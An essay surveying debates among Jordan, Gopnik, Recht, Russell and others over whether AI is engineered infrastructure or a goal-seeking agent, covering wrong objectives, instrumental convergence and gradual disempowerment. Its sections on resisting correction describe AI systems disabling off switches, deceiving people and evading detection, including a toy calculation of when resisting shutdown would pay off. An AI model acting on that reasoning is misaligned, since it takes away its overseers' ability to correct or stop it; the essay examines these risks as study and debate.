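In one of the published comments, the statistician David Donoho was harsher than Jordan about machine learning. He wrote that people record what they do when faced with a task, and a program reuses the recording to make new decisions. He called this "recycled intelligence" and argued that it was not augmentation, because it does not widen the range of things people can do. He also thought it risky, and gave the example of a spelling checker, which is as likely to introduce memorable errors into a careful speller's text as to improve it.

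This is close to Gopnik's view of large models, but Hanson's memory of an early backgammon program counts against it. Gerald Tesauro of IBM had trained a network on games he played against himself. Hanson asked what would happen when it played someone better than Tesauro. Later Tesauro had two networks play each other for about a month, and wrote to Hanson that the program was now beating him and that he didn't know how. Once the program could learn from winning and losing, the quality of recorded human play no longer limited it. Training on problems with checkable answers relies on the same principle.

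The computer scientist Barbara Grosz (2019) was more sympathetic in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence"*. She agreed that the field needed an engineering discipline and that its systems "should be built to work as claimed", but thought Jordan had missed a lesson from AI's history and an important part of the engineering problem.

### What Martians would imitate

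Jordan proposed an alternative to imitating the brain in his reply to the comments, *Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics*. He imagined Martian computer scientists studying Earth for ideas. They would notice brains, but would find it very hard to work out how a hundred billion intricate cells produce thought. Then they might notice that almost every restaurant in a city has the ingredients for every dish on its menu, every day. Many people make this happen through small decisions, each knowing very little of the whole, and nobody plans the result. The system adapts to bad weather, works in villages and capitals, and has lasted for thousands of years. Jordan thinks the Martians would call it intelligent and find it easier to copy than a brain.

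Jordan applied this to an app that recommends routes to the airport. The app is useful while few people have it, but once many do, it sends them all down the same road and creates the traffic jam they hoped to avoid. The designers could assign people to different roads, but the app has no information about which drivers are in a hurry. Jordan thinks it absurd to try to find out by collecting more data about everyone, because such preferences change from moment to moment and people would not want a company to know them. He would let drivers in a hurry pay for the faster road, and let the rest save their money for another day.

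If the fast road were free, every driver would have a reason to say yes when a chatbot asked whether she was in a hurry. Charging for the road makes that claim cost money, which is an advantage however clever the software is. But what a driver will pay depends on her wealth as well as her hurry, so a rich driver on her way to lunch may outbid a poor one who is about to miss a flight. Jordan accepts that markets need regulation. He told Hanson that a market is "not one kind of thing" and gave the example of kidney exchanges, which match donors with patients without letting anybody bid.

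### From the 2018 essay to the collectivist perspective

Jordan's 2025 paper extends this argument to large models. When many people's contributions agree, Jordan says, a model turns the agreement into useful abstractions, which strengthen the illusion of talking to a person. A culture also stores stories, opinions and abstractions, and he adds that cultures have personalities. He allows that the parts of a collective can be "intelligent (in a cognitive sense)", a less restrictive position than that of the *Science* article.

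He thinks that building systems for such collectives takes three styles of thinking. Programmers learn computational thinking, which covers how to divide a large system into modules and process data efficiently. A bank that wants to know its customers' average balance needs little else. Inferential thinking is needed when the question is about somebody who is not in the data. A hospital has records of past patients, but a doctor wants to know how the next one will respond. She has to consider what population the earlier patients came from, how they got into the records, and how far to trust the prediction. Economic thinking recognises that the people who supply data have interests of their own. For example, a company that wants approval for a self-driving car knows more about its faults than the regulator does.

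In the interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, Jordan explained the economic style by comparing it with physics. Newton's law predicts where a moving body will go, while an engineer who wants a bridge to stand works backwards from that goal to a design. Similarly, game theory predicts what self-interested players will do under given rules, while mechanism design works backwards from a desired result to rules that would produce it.

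Existing disciplines combine these styles in pairs. Machine learning combines computation and inference, econometrics combines inference and economics, and algorithmic game theory combines computation and economics. Jordan knows of no established field that combines all three. In 2015 he and his colleagues designed Data 8, a first-year course at Berkeley that teaches computation and inference together. Students receive two columns of numbers, one from people who had a treatment and one from people who did not. They pool the numbers, shuffle them, split them into two columns again and measure the difference. After many shuffles they can see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the real one. More than 1,500 students take the course each semester, and Jordan would now like to add auctions and contracts. His research with colleagues includes methods for correcting a model's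 predictions with a small amount of reliable data, contracts for regulators, and the design of markets for data.

Jordan's most concrete example of a whole system is a market for recorded music. A streaming service usually connects musicians with listeners and keeps control of the money. Jordan's design adds a third party, the brands that need music for their products and advertising. One recommendation system matches songs to listeners and another matches songs to brands. Artists receive a payment as soon as a brand uses their song, and other brands can see how the audience reacts and may approach the artist themselves. United Masters uses this design and has signed more than 1.5 million musicians. Jordan, who sits on the company's board, describes it as a collectivist AI system that has created jobs, though the number of musicians signed does not measure how many make a living. The example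 still shows what he means by engineering, since the prediction software is ordinary and most of the design work goes into deciding who pays whom.

Large models do poorly by these standards, mainly because of how they handle uncertainty. Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk that a model's statement that it is very sure is probably copied from what people on the internet said when asked the same thing. A patient who hears that the survival figures for an operation are ten years old will trust them less, but he does not think models make such adjustments in any principled way, which is the same problem as with the ultrasound scan. His explanation describes pretraining well, but developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, so he has identified a fault in how they have built these systems more than a limit on what they could build.

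### Ducks on a lake

Jordan also uses an example from animal behaviour to question what it means to decide rationally. The example features ducks in the interview and mice in a maze in the paper. In the duck version, the birds have learned that one side of a lake tends to have twice as much grain as the other. They go to the better side about two-thirds of the time, whereas a textbook decision-maker would go there every day. Psychologists call the ducks' behaviour probability matching, and people do it too.

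For an animal alone it is a mistake. Suppose food appears on the left in two trials out of three and on the right in the third. A mouse that always goes left eats in 67 per cent of trials. One that matches the probabilities eats in

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9,

or about 56 per cent.

The result changes when there is a flock. Suppose 90 ducks share a lake with 60 portions of grain on the left and 30 on the right, and the ducks on each side divide the grain there equally. If all 90 go left, each gets two-thirds of a portion and 30 portions go uneaten. A duck that then moved to the right would get all 30, so the arrangement would not last. If 60 go left and 30 go right, every duck gets one portion. A duck that then switched from left to right would get 30/31 of a portion, and one that switched from right to left would get 60/61. No duck can gain by moving, so this arrangement is a Nash equilibrium.

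The ducks do not need a leader to arrive at roughly this split. Let each one choose independently, going left with probability 2/3. Sixty will go left on average, and on most days the number will be within about nine of that. A duck that expects the other 89 to behave this way can work out its average meal on each side:

left: 60 × E[1 / (1 + number of others on the left)] = 1 − (1/3)^90

right: 30 × E[1 / (1 + number of others on the right)] = 1 − (2/3)^90

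Both sides offer a duck so close to one portion that it gains almost nothing by preferring either. Matching the probabilities is therefore an equilibrium for the flock, to within a tiny fraction of a grain. Jordan, citing the economists Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo, finds it appealing to explain the habit as a product of evolution in animals that usually fed in groups. An animal alone in a laboratory maze would then be following a rule that suited its ancestors.

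The airport app has the same problem as sending every duck to the left. It gives each of a million users the answer that would be best for one person alone. Better information would not help, because the information is already correct. The advice needs to vary somewhat from user to user.

The ducks' equilibrium happens to feed the most birds, but equilibria are often wasteful. Drivers who each pick their fastest road can end up with longer journeys than a planner would have given them, and two companies can be trapped in a price war that neither wants. Designers therefore have to choose the rules carefully, as Jordan says. Every duck in the example is an agent, so the argument shows that studying one agent by itself can mislead, not that there are no agents.

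### Recht on the rational machine

The mouse that always goes left meets a standard of rationality whose history Recht tells in *The Irrational Decision*. In the 1940s, mathematicians set out to design computers that would be ideal decision-makers, and they settled on a definition that makes every decision a question of statistics. One lists the possible actions and their outcomes, gives each outcome a probability *P* and a value *U*, and chooses the action *a* with the largest

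Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome),

which is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by how probable they are. Recht follows this idea through optimisation, game theory, statistical testing and machine learning. He thinks it has done a great deal of good in speeding up computers and in regulating medicines. He objects to treating it as the measure of all good decisions.

Diet planning is one of his examples. In 1945 the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that would give a man enough of nine nutrients. Choosing among 77 foods at 1939 prices, he got the cost down to $39.93 a year by trial and error. Two years later, clerks with desk calculators applied George Dantzig's new simplex method and found the true minimum, $39.69. The difference was only 24 cents, but the simplex method was a general procedure that would also work for factories and airlines. Dantzig later tried it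 on his own meals, asking for the most filling diet within a limit on calories. The computer's answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he ruled out vinegar, the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day.

The mathematics was correct both times, but Dantzig had left out something any cook would know. Russell's worry about machines that pursue slightly wrong objectives begins with the same kind of failure. Recht would use optimisation only for clear, measurable goals. His enthusiasm for coding agents is consistent with this, since a program's running time is a very clear goal.

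When people say that some values have no common measure, economists' standard reply is that a government that funds road safety instead of a new cancer drug has made a trade-off, whether or not it wrote down a number. They add that writing the number down would at least let people criticise it. This is a good argument for being explicit, but it does not show that the computation made the decision. Somebody still had to choose the number, and citizens who disagree about it cannot settle their disagreement by rerunning the program.

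Jordan thinks that machine learning has too little mathematics of the right kind and would add game theory and equilibria to it, while Recht includes game theory in the tradition he criticises. Jordan's model of a data market defines social welfare as the sum of the gains to users, platforms and data buyers, and he suggests that a regulator could compare two equilibria and prefer the one with the higher total. Recht's remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off" applies to this sum as much as to computer scientists' proposals. Jordan would answer that he does not want to be "the God figure at the top" who decides what people value, and that a market lets them express it for themselves. But somebody still has to decide what may be sold in the market and whose losses count, and Recht's objection applies to those decisions.

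### Building without Maxwell's equations

Jordan ends his 2025 paper by comparing AI with chemical and electrical engineering. Both fields brought complicated phenomena under control through modular designs that people could inspect. Engineers could build a large plant piece by piece, find the part that had failed and repair it, and regulators and other interested people could follow what was going on. AI has nothing like this yet. Jordan adds that "We are winging it" in AI, which has no counterpart to Schrödinger's equation and Maxwell's equations. Engineers in the older fields could use those equations to understand what their simplified rules were approximating.

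The history of chemical engineering is more encouraging than Jordan makes it sound. Universities were teaching the subject in the 1880s, and Arthur D. Little named its basic modules, the "unit operations" such as distilling and filtering, in 1915. Schrödinger didn't publish his equation until 1926, so chemical engineers had organised their field around reliable empirical rules before they had the underlying physics. Jordan told Hanson that people built chemical factories partly by trial and error, before the science was complete. A young field can evidently make a lot of progress without fundamental equations if it has dependable parts, and the lack of such parts may be the more serious gap in AI.

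Recht had made a sharper complaint in 2017 with Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google. A paper they had written ten years before won an award at NeurIPS, then called NIPS, and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. The comparison was not entirely an insult, since alchemists made real advances in metallurgy and glass-making, though they also believed they could turn lead into gold. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs but not for systems that would influence health care and public debate. He described a colleague whose network stopped working after another team changed how some underlying software rounded numbers. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let engineers predict such failures.

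Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, objected strongly. He pointed out that inventions have usually come before the theory that explains them. People had telescopes before they had a good theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. Rejecting working methods until someone could explain them would have held back both. The methods have kept improving since 2017, which supports LeCun on that point. But steam boilers also exploded for decades while engineers learned to make them safe, so his examples do not resolve Rahimi's concern about where people should use a technology they do not understand.

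Jordan is less worried about poorly understood systems than Rahimi and Recht were. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that he doesn't "think it's bad to build systems you don't understand", as long as people put the right things around them. If a bank's neural network refused someone a loan, he would find fifty past applicants whom the network treats as similar to her, rather than show her its internal workings. She would see which of them got loans and how they differed, so that she could do something about the refusal.

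Such an explanation is useful to the applicant, though it may not describe what actually led the network to refuse her. Jordan's interviewer raised a deeper difficulty with judging a system only by its behaviour, using the old philosophical example of the hen that expects food from the farmer every morning until the morning he wrings its neck. A long record of good behaviour is reliable evidence only while the conditions that produced it continue. The interviewer suggested AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, as a real case, and Jordan agreed. He and his colleagues had found it accurate overall but sometimes badly biased on a new scientific question, with nothing in its output to indicate the bias. His remedy is to collect some fresh measurements for each new question, which works when somebody knows that the question is new.

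### Engineered products and agents

Jordan told Hanson that he had no problem with "AI" as an aspiration but disliked the word "autonomy". He said that a sky full of planes that each decided what to do would probably be chaos, and that people need machines that communicate and cooperate.

Jordan made the same objection at greater length in *How AI Fails Us* (2021), written with James Evans and five others. They criticised the goal of building autonomous systems that outperform people at one task after another. They thought that people pursuing this goal misunderstood intelligence, which they saw as dependent on relations between people, and that it would concentrate power in a small technical elite. They preferred projects that help people work together, such as Wikipedia and the Taiwanese government's use of software to find proposals on which opposing groups of citizens agree. They also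 called the pursuit of autonomous machines unproductive, a claim that is less convincing now that programmers leave coding agents to work for hours. Their warning about concentrated power remains more convincing, since few organisations can raise the money to train a leading model.

Evans also co-wrote the *Science* article with Gopnik, and both texts contrast institutions such as markets with the idea of a solitary artificial mind. Farrell, Gopnik and their co-authors say that large models are not agents, whereas *How AI Fails Us* says that researchers should stop trying to build autonomous machines, a recommendation that would have little point if such machines were impossible.

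Calling AI an engineering discipline leaves open whether its products are agents. An autopilot is a product of engineering, just as a bridge is, but it is also an agent in the basic sense because, like a thermostat, it acts on the difference between what it measures and a target. Jordan cites autopilots as a model of good design because they do most of the flying while a pilot can take over. For a lecture at the London School of Economics in October 2026, he proposed considering AI on two levels at once, as a single machine or agent and as the network of people, machines and institutions in which it operates.

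Jordan has also said that he is "not comfortable with autonomous robots that might go 'haywire'", and he sees markets as part of the answer. He told Hanson that a bad actor in a market can do only limited harm, because the other participants respond and the rules can reward better behaviour. That is true of a trader who depends on many others and can easily lose their business, but less so of a participant that has grown too large to avoid. Jordan himself describes Spotify as close to a monopoly that has little incentive to pay musicians properly.

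## What these views deny in the case for dangerous AI agents

Russell's case for worrying about AI starts from the way his field defines intelligence. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a United States Senate forum that AI researchers had borrowed their definition from accounts of rationality in philosophy and economics. A machine is intelligent, on this definition, to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. The agentic-risk argument then runs roughly like this:

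1. Developers build AI systems to achieve objectives, and the systems are getting better at it.
2. Some of the objectives will be wrong, because people specify them badly or because a system picks them up in training without anyone knowing what they are.
3. A capable system with a wrong objective has reason to stop people from correcting it, since correction would keep it from achieving that objective.
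4. If the system is more capable than the people trying to correct it, they may never regain control, and the harm may be permanent.

### Wrong objectives

Gopnik, Jordan and Recht all give reasons to believe step 2. Russell calls it the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Russell's real-life example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its developers designed it to maximise clicks or attention, and in his view it learned to manipulate users and polarise societies.

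Gopnik uses the same example in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, a column for the Association for Psychological Science, and adds that people are often bad at knowing what they want. She realised she would finish the column on time only if she turned off the internet. A system that inferred her goals from her behaviour on an ordinary morning might conclude that she wanted to scroll.

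Jordan thinks people's preferences change too quickly for any designer to collect them in advance, and Recht tells the story of Dantzig's vinegar diet. Both give reasons to expect that anyone who writes down an objective for a whole society will get it wrong.

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about what people really want, which he expects to make them more controllable and deferential. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a machine thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead without asking is worth, on average,

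0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If the machine shows her the plan first, and she stops it whenever it is bad, the average rises to

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

So the machine does better by leaving her in control of the off switch. This advantage disappears if the machine is certain that the plan is good or thinks she is a poor judge. If she decides by tossing a coin, asking her is worth only 1.

Recht and Russell agree that nobody should set a machine to maximise a fixed objective on society's behalf. Recht concludes that people should make such decisions themselves, while Russell hopes to build machines that can safely help.

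### Whether the systems have objectives

Gopnik and her co-authors reject step 1 as a description of large models because, by their standard, an agent must come up with new goals. Russell's essay sets a much lower standard, counting anything that perceives and acts as an agent, and he applies the concept to software and corporations as well as people. A chess program that reads the board, moves the pieces and wins is an agent in Russell's sense, but not in Gopnik's, because it did not choose to play chess.

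Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, had already said that the danger comes from "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", whether or not the machine becomes conscious or malevolent. They warned that people may be unable to predict or undo the effects of such a process. Showing that a model has no inner life, or no goals that it thought up for itself, therefore does not refute step 1. That would require showing that models do not steer towards results at all.

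Gopnik's column makes that harder to argue. She writes that reinforcement learning gives a machine a goal, such as winning at chess, which it keeps trying to reach. When she wrote the column, GPT-3 was an impressive language model, and she could describe its goal as predicting the next few words. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models on long tasks with checkable results. The finished model may pursue a different goal from the one used in training, but Russell would find that alarming, since it is one way objectives go wrong.

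Russell thinks pretraining might supply goals too. He told the senators that developers train large language models to imitate people, so one should expect the models to acquire human-like objectives, though nobody can say what these are or what might activate them. To predict what a salesman will write next, for example, it helps to represent that he wants to make a sale.

In a talk earlier in 2023, Russell had explained why copying a goal differs from understanding it. A robot that learns he likes coffee can bring him a cup, but one that copies his goal would want to drink the coffee itself. He also gave the example of wanting to become ruler of the universe, where it matters a great deal whether the person or the robot succeeds. In his reply, Russell accepts that models come from human culture, but this worries him because that culture is full of people pursuing their own goals.

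Cohen and Hutter (2025) are less worried. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they examine six arguments that a very advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and explain why they think those arguments fail. Their simplest point is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a good imitator would be very unlikely to do so. This is reassuring, but human history doesn't show what a person would do if they could run as a million fast copies. The argument also covers only imitators, and a model later trained with rewards is no longer just an imitator. Cohen and Hutter do worry about some other kinds of AI.

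Recht's criticism applies to the definition of intelligence that Russell starts from. A review of Recht's book *The Irrational Decision* for the Mathematical Association of America describes a chapter on rival accounts of how people decide. Psychologists in Daniel Kahneman's tradition treat people as predictably irrational and offer them checklists, while Gary Klein's school studies how people make decisions in real situations. If experts decide well without maximising anything, then optimising is not the same as being intelligent, and a powerful optimiser can still be unintelligent.

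But Russell's argument requires only that the optimiser be effective, and a foolish one would be worse. Dantzig's program did no harm because it printed a list, which he read before he went shopping. An agent that could make purchases might have ordered the 500 gallons of vinegar. Recht would have a person check the answer before acting on it, which works as long as people are willing to do the checking. Hedgecock, in *Messy people vs authoritarian systems*, observes that the book deals with the technology's limitations rather than its dangers.

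### Today's models and later ones

Farrell and colleagues write that people can debate how much to worry now about future systems that are more like agents, but they treat this as a separate question from the effects of large models. Russell would agree that the questions are separate, but he cares about the one on agents. In 2023 he called large language models "probably a piece of the AGI [artificial general intelligence] puzzle" and pointed out that many groups were already trying to build agents with them. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), a press interview, describes him as sceptical that chatbots will lead to AGI and quotes him as saying that "we may have reached pretty much the plateau". Progress since then is evidence against a plateau, but his remark shows that someone can share Gopnik's low opinion of chatbots and still fear what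 comes after them.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) aims to find holes in the argument, but she also gives a reason to expect more agents. Goal-directed behaviour is likely to be valuable, so companies have an incentive to build goal-directed systems.

People often confuse whether something is close with whether it is dangerous. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked experts when superintelligence would arrive. About two-thirds chose "more than 25 years", and Etzioni presented the results as evidence that few of them saw AI as a threat to humanity. Russell had given that answer himself. He and Dafoe replied that by the same logic people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

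Dafoe and Russell also recalled Lord Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake does not make other sceptics wrong, but he knew the existing methods as well as anyone, and that knowledge did little to help him foresee a method that nobody had yet thought of.

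### Whether a capable system would resist correction

Step 3 is based on an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. Whatever a system is trying to do, it will usually do it better if it stays switched on and has more resources. Russell therefore expects that more intelligent systems could pre-empt interference, acquire resources and deceive people about their intentions.

Gopnik rejects this picture of intelligence. Belshaw, in *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, quotes her conversation with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. Gopnik says people imagine intelligence as a mysterious substance, and think that having more of it brings more power. She says cognitive scientists instead find many different abilities, and being very good at one can make a creature worse at another. The more intelligent animals are also more cooperative,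 with longer childhoods and more adults to look after the young. She thinks an intelligent system usually tries to stay in a stable state where it can survive, rather than gather all it can. Even a brine shrimp wants to eat enough and avoid predators, but it does not want all the krill in the ocean.

Her point about greed is good, because a system has less reason to grab resources if its goal can be satisfied than if its goal has no limit. But an animal that wants only to stay alive still has an excellent reason to resist interference, as it does when it avoids predators. Cooperation among large-brained animals comes from an evolutionary history that no AI system has had. Humans are extremely cooperative with one another, but this has not protected many other species from them.

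The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) finds a different weakness. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. It is much easier to show that power would be useful to a system than to show that the system would try to take enough of it to disempower humanity.

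A simple case makes the gap visible. Suppose a system cares only about finishing a task. If it behaves, people will interrupt it with probability *p*. If it tries to disable its off switch, they will catch it and shut it down with probability *q*, and otherwise it will finish. Its chances of finishing are

behaving: 1 − p

resisting: 1 − q

so it does better by resisting only if *q* is smaller than *p*. With a 5 per cent chance of interruption and a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, it should behave. A wrong objective does not automatically lead to rebellion, which supports Thorstad. But *q* should fall as systems get better at avoiding detection, so the good behaviour of a weak system says little about how a stronger one with the same objective would behave.

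### Whether people could put things right

Gopnik's historical examples suggest a hopeful answer to step 4. She asks Mitchell to imagine someone in 1880 proposing to put electricity into everybody's houses, when people knew it could burn things down. The idea was dangerous, and household electricity works only because of an elaborate system of regulation. She makes the same point about print, which needed editors.

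People made mistakes with both electricity and print, and then corrected them. After a house fire, the neighbours could still write a building code. Russell claims that some mistakes with AI could leave people unable to correct them, and neither electricity nor print tests that claim.

Gopnik and Russell still both want regulation. Gopnik says that anyone who opens a hot-dog stand has to follow all sorts of rules, according to the John Templeton Foundation, which supported a talk she gave in Los Angeles. She wants laws on payment for creators, liability for misinformation and the power of the few companies that control advanced AI. Russell would make developers show that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of medicines and aircraft must. At a minimum, he wants proof that the system will not copy itself or break into other computers. These proposals don't conflict, though a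 legislature may not have time for both sets.

### Jordan on science fiction

In May 2026 the interviewer for Machine Learning Street Talk told Jordan that Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who also warns of disaster, described the technology as an agent that improves itself. The interviewer suggested that this seemed a little like science fiction, and Jordan agreed.

He doubts that the success of large models shows that researchers have worked out how the brain learns. He thinks AI will make mathematicians faster without replacing them. He says recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "just feels like a metaphor", and he does not expect robots to take over.

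These claims do not address most of Russell's argument, which does not depend on networks resembling brains. Jordan did not discuss whether a capable system with a wrong objective would resist correction. His doubt about self-improvement is more relevant, because people might have longer to notice a problem if systems did not improve themselves. But he gave little reason for this doubt beyond saying that engineers have always worked with algorithms that improve.

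His other claims are about how such talk affects people in their twenties. They want to build things that help their families, he said, but famous researchers tell them either that AI will probably wipe out humanity or that superintelligence will soon leave them nothing to do. He called this "so demoralizing" and said that it bothered him most. He has taught a great many students and may well be right about the effect, but a warning can be demoralising and still be true. Jordan did not separate these questions when he said of one idea, fusing artificial brains into something of incalculable power, "Whether it's even true or not, it's worth not even thinking about it." That is sensible advice only if the idea is a remote fantasy rather than a real danger.

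Jordan worries more about the relationship between labour and capital than about AI deciding to take over. He also complained that the warnings contain no economic thinking. That complaint is unfair to Russell, at least. According to Fortune (2026), Russell believes that the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to disarm. He says none can do so alone, because competitors would quickly take the company's place and its investors would remove the chief executive. Economists would recognise this as an equilibrium that nobody wants, like the price wars that Jordan's approach is meant to prevent.

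### The claim that superintelligence is a distraction

Farrell and colleagues say that the story of large models as superintelligent agents "actively distracts from the real problems and opportunities". They blame optimists as much as pessimists. Gopnik told the writer of the Templeton account that the golem story "is actually a distraction from the real worries". Several people at her talk had said she might be underestimating the risks of AI that influences life-and-death decisions. News had come out that week that the American military was using AI to help plan attacks. Gopnik replied that she did not mean to minimise the stakes.

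With military AI, it can be hard to tell which worries are real. A system that recommends targets can get people killed without having any goals of its own. If it also chose and attacked the targets, its objective and how people could stop it would matter too.

The distraction claim is partly about priorities and partly about cause and effect. Russell's Senate statement deals with biased decisions, disinformation, manipulation and lost jobs before it turns to extinction, so a person can consider both immediate harms and extinction. But one witness is weak evidence about the public. In survey experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in *PNAS* in 2025, headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is stronger evidence against the distraction claim as a claim about public concern. The claim could still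 be true of legislators' time and research money, which are more limited than people's capacity to worry.

### Disempowerment without a rebellion

Someone who shares Jordan's concern about labour and capital can expect a catastrophe even if no machine seeks power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately by voting and by choosing what to buy. They are also protected because the systems need human work and thought to run, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. If AI did most of the work better and more cheaply, people would lose that protection.

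Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour. Companies supply coffee because people have money to buy it, and people have money mainly because they work. If AI does the work, the money goes elsewhere, and companies produce for whoever has it. People might live comfortably for a time on investments or state benefits but lose their say in what the economy is for. Rising wages would not be a reliable sign of safety. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages grow during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete.

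A state that depends on taxing its citizens has reason to educate them and listen to them. Governments that depend on oil money have less reason to do so, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments that depend on taxes from AI profits. Rulers have also always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse an order. Automated forces would remove that check.

Culture has depended on people too, because ideas needed people to hold them and pass them on, and a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of how this could change. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies now produce a similar character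 after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

Taxing AI profits and sharing them among citizens could make matters worse, because citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. Making AI systems obedient would not be enough, because each system could do what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence.

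This argument shares much with the cultural view. It is about markets, bureaucracies and culture, and Farrell and colleagues are also concerned about concentrated ownership. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace human thought in all its cultural roles, while Farrell and colleagues hold that cultural technologies would have nothing to work with if people stopped innovating. If Gopnik is right about that, people would keep some bargaining power, though perhaps only a few of them would, since a society might still need scientists but no longer need clerks.

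For a catastrophe to happen, people would also have to put up with the events leading to it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Every feedback loop in these scenarios makes the danger worse, whereas real people organise and fight back. People also act on what they expect. Customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and Jedlička thinks that expecting very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the AI exists.

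Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, and that states with automated surveillance could stop protests before they grew. But they say more about why resistance might fail than about when it has worked, so Jedlička's criticism is largely fair. It is not very comforting, because the conflicts he has in mind could also do great damage.

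### Raising a machine

At the Los Angeles talk, someone asked Gopnik what would change her mind about current AI. She described a system that could explore the external world by itself and change what it thought as a result, which would bring it closer to the intelligence of a two-year-old.

Her column considers how people should treat such a system. She says that part of intelligence is recognising that the world has changed and that one's goals should change with it. More intelligence may therefore bring more autonomy, whether or not anyone wants it. She is uneasy about building "robot Stepford Wives" that suppress their own goals and persuade people that they are doing what they were asked to do.

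Gopnik proposes to learn from parents, grandparents and teachers, because every generation faces its own alignment problem. It has to produce independent people who share its values but can revise or reject them, since they will live in a different world. Carers pass on what they know and give children a protected place to experiment. In a contract, Gopnik argues, each side trades off its own interests against the other's, whereas a carer extends her own interests to include the child's. Her fictional model is Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, in which people bring up AIs and must work out when to dictate and when to let go.

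In the *Los Angeles Review of Books* conversation she adds that nobody is "in the ballpark" of raising AIs as if they were humans. The comparison has other limits. Children are born with human needs and feelings, so their carers don't have to instil everything. They also spend years smaller and weaker than the adults around them, and they can't make copies of themselves. Parents who fail raise one difficult adult, but a company might run millions of copies of a badly raised model.

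Gopnik also wants a different outcome than Russell does. He asks how people can "maintain power, forever," over entities more powerful than themselves, whereas good parents expect to lose power over their children. Russell's proposed machine would keep trying to find out what people want, but one raised as Gopnik describes would eventually want things for itself, and people would have to trust that they had raised it well. She acknowledges the risk in a parenthesis when she says that human goals have by and large served the whole community ("at least, so far").

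### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts that researchers can check:

- Gopnik and Russell should expect different things when someone blocks a model's usual way of completing a task. A system that pursues a result will look for another route, even in an unfamiliar setting. A system that only continues familiar patterns will tend to stop or go wrong.
- If imitation gives models human goals, as Russell suspects, researchers should find models acting on wants that no user or developer gave them. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would help to show where such wants come from.
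- Tests can show whether systems evade correction when doing so would help them finish a task, and whether they do it more often as they become more capable or when they seem to be unobserved.
- Gopnik's own test is whether a system can explore something new, form an idea about how it works and change that idea when the evidence goes against it.
- Kulveit and colleagues propose to measure human influence directly, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much widely read or watched material comes from AI.
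- Surveys of students, and records of what they choose to study and build, could show whether talk of extinction discourages them as much as Jordan fears.

Step 4 is much harder to check, because testing it directly would mean losing control of a very capable system and seeing whether anyone could regain it. Researchers can study smaller failures in which people did regain control, and ask how much the recovery depended on the system being less capable than the people involved.

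## Experiments that compare children with models

Gopnik's claim that large models imitate but do not innovate rests partly on experiments by her group, which gives models tasks that psychologists designed for children. The reasoning is that if a model that has learned only from text can do something, text is enough to teach it. If the model fails where a four-year-old succeeds, the skill may depend on contact with the world. The second inference is weaker, because a model can also fail because of its small size, its training or the wording of the question.

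In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) said they wanted to know which skills come from which kinds of learning and data, and were not looking for a "gotcha" test of whether models are intelligent agents.

### Drawing a circle without a compass

In one of their tasks, participants had to draw a circle without a compass, and could choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. A ruler is often used with a compass but doesn't help draw a circle. A teapot looks nothing like a compass, but a person can trace its round bottom. In a separate question, participants picked which of the same three objects would "go best" with a compass, which is the ruler. The psychologists treated this question as a measure of imitation, because the answer is a familiar association, and the circle task as a measure of innovation.

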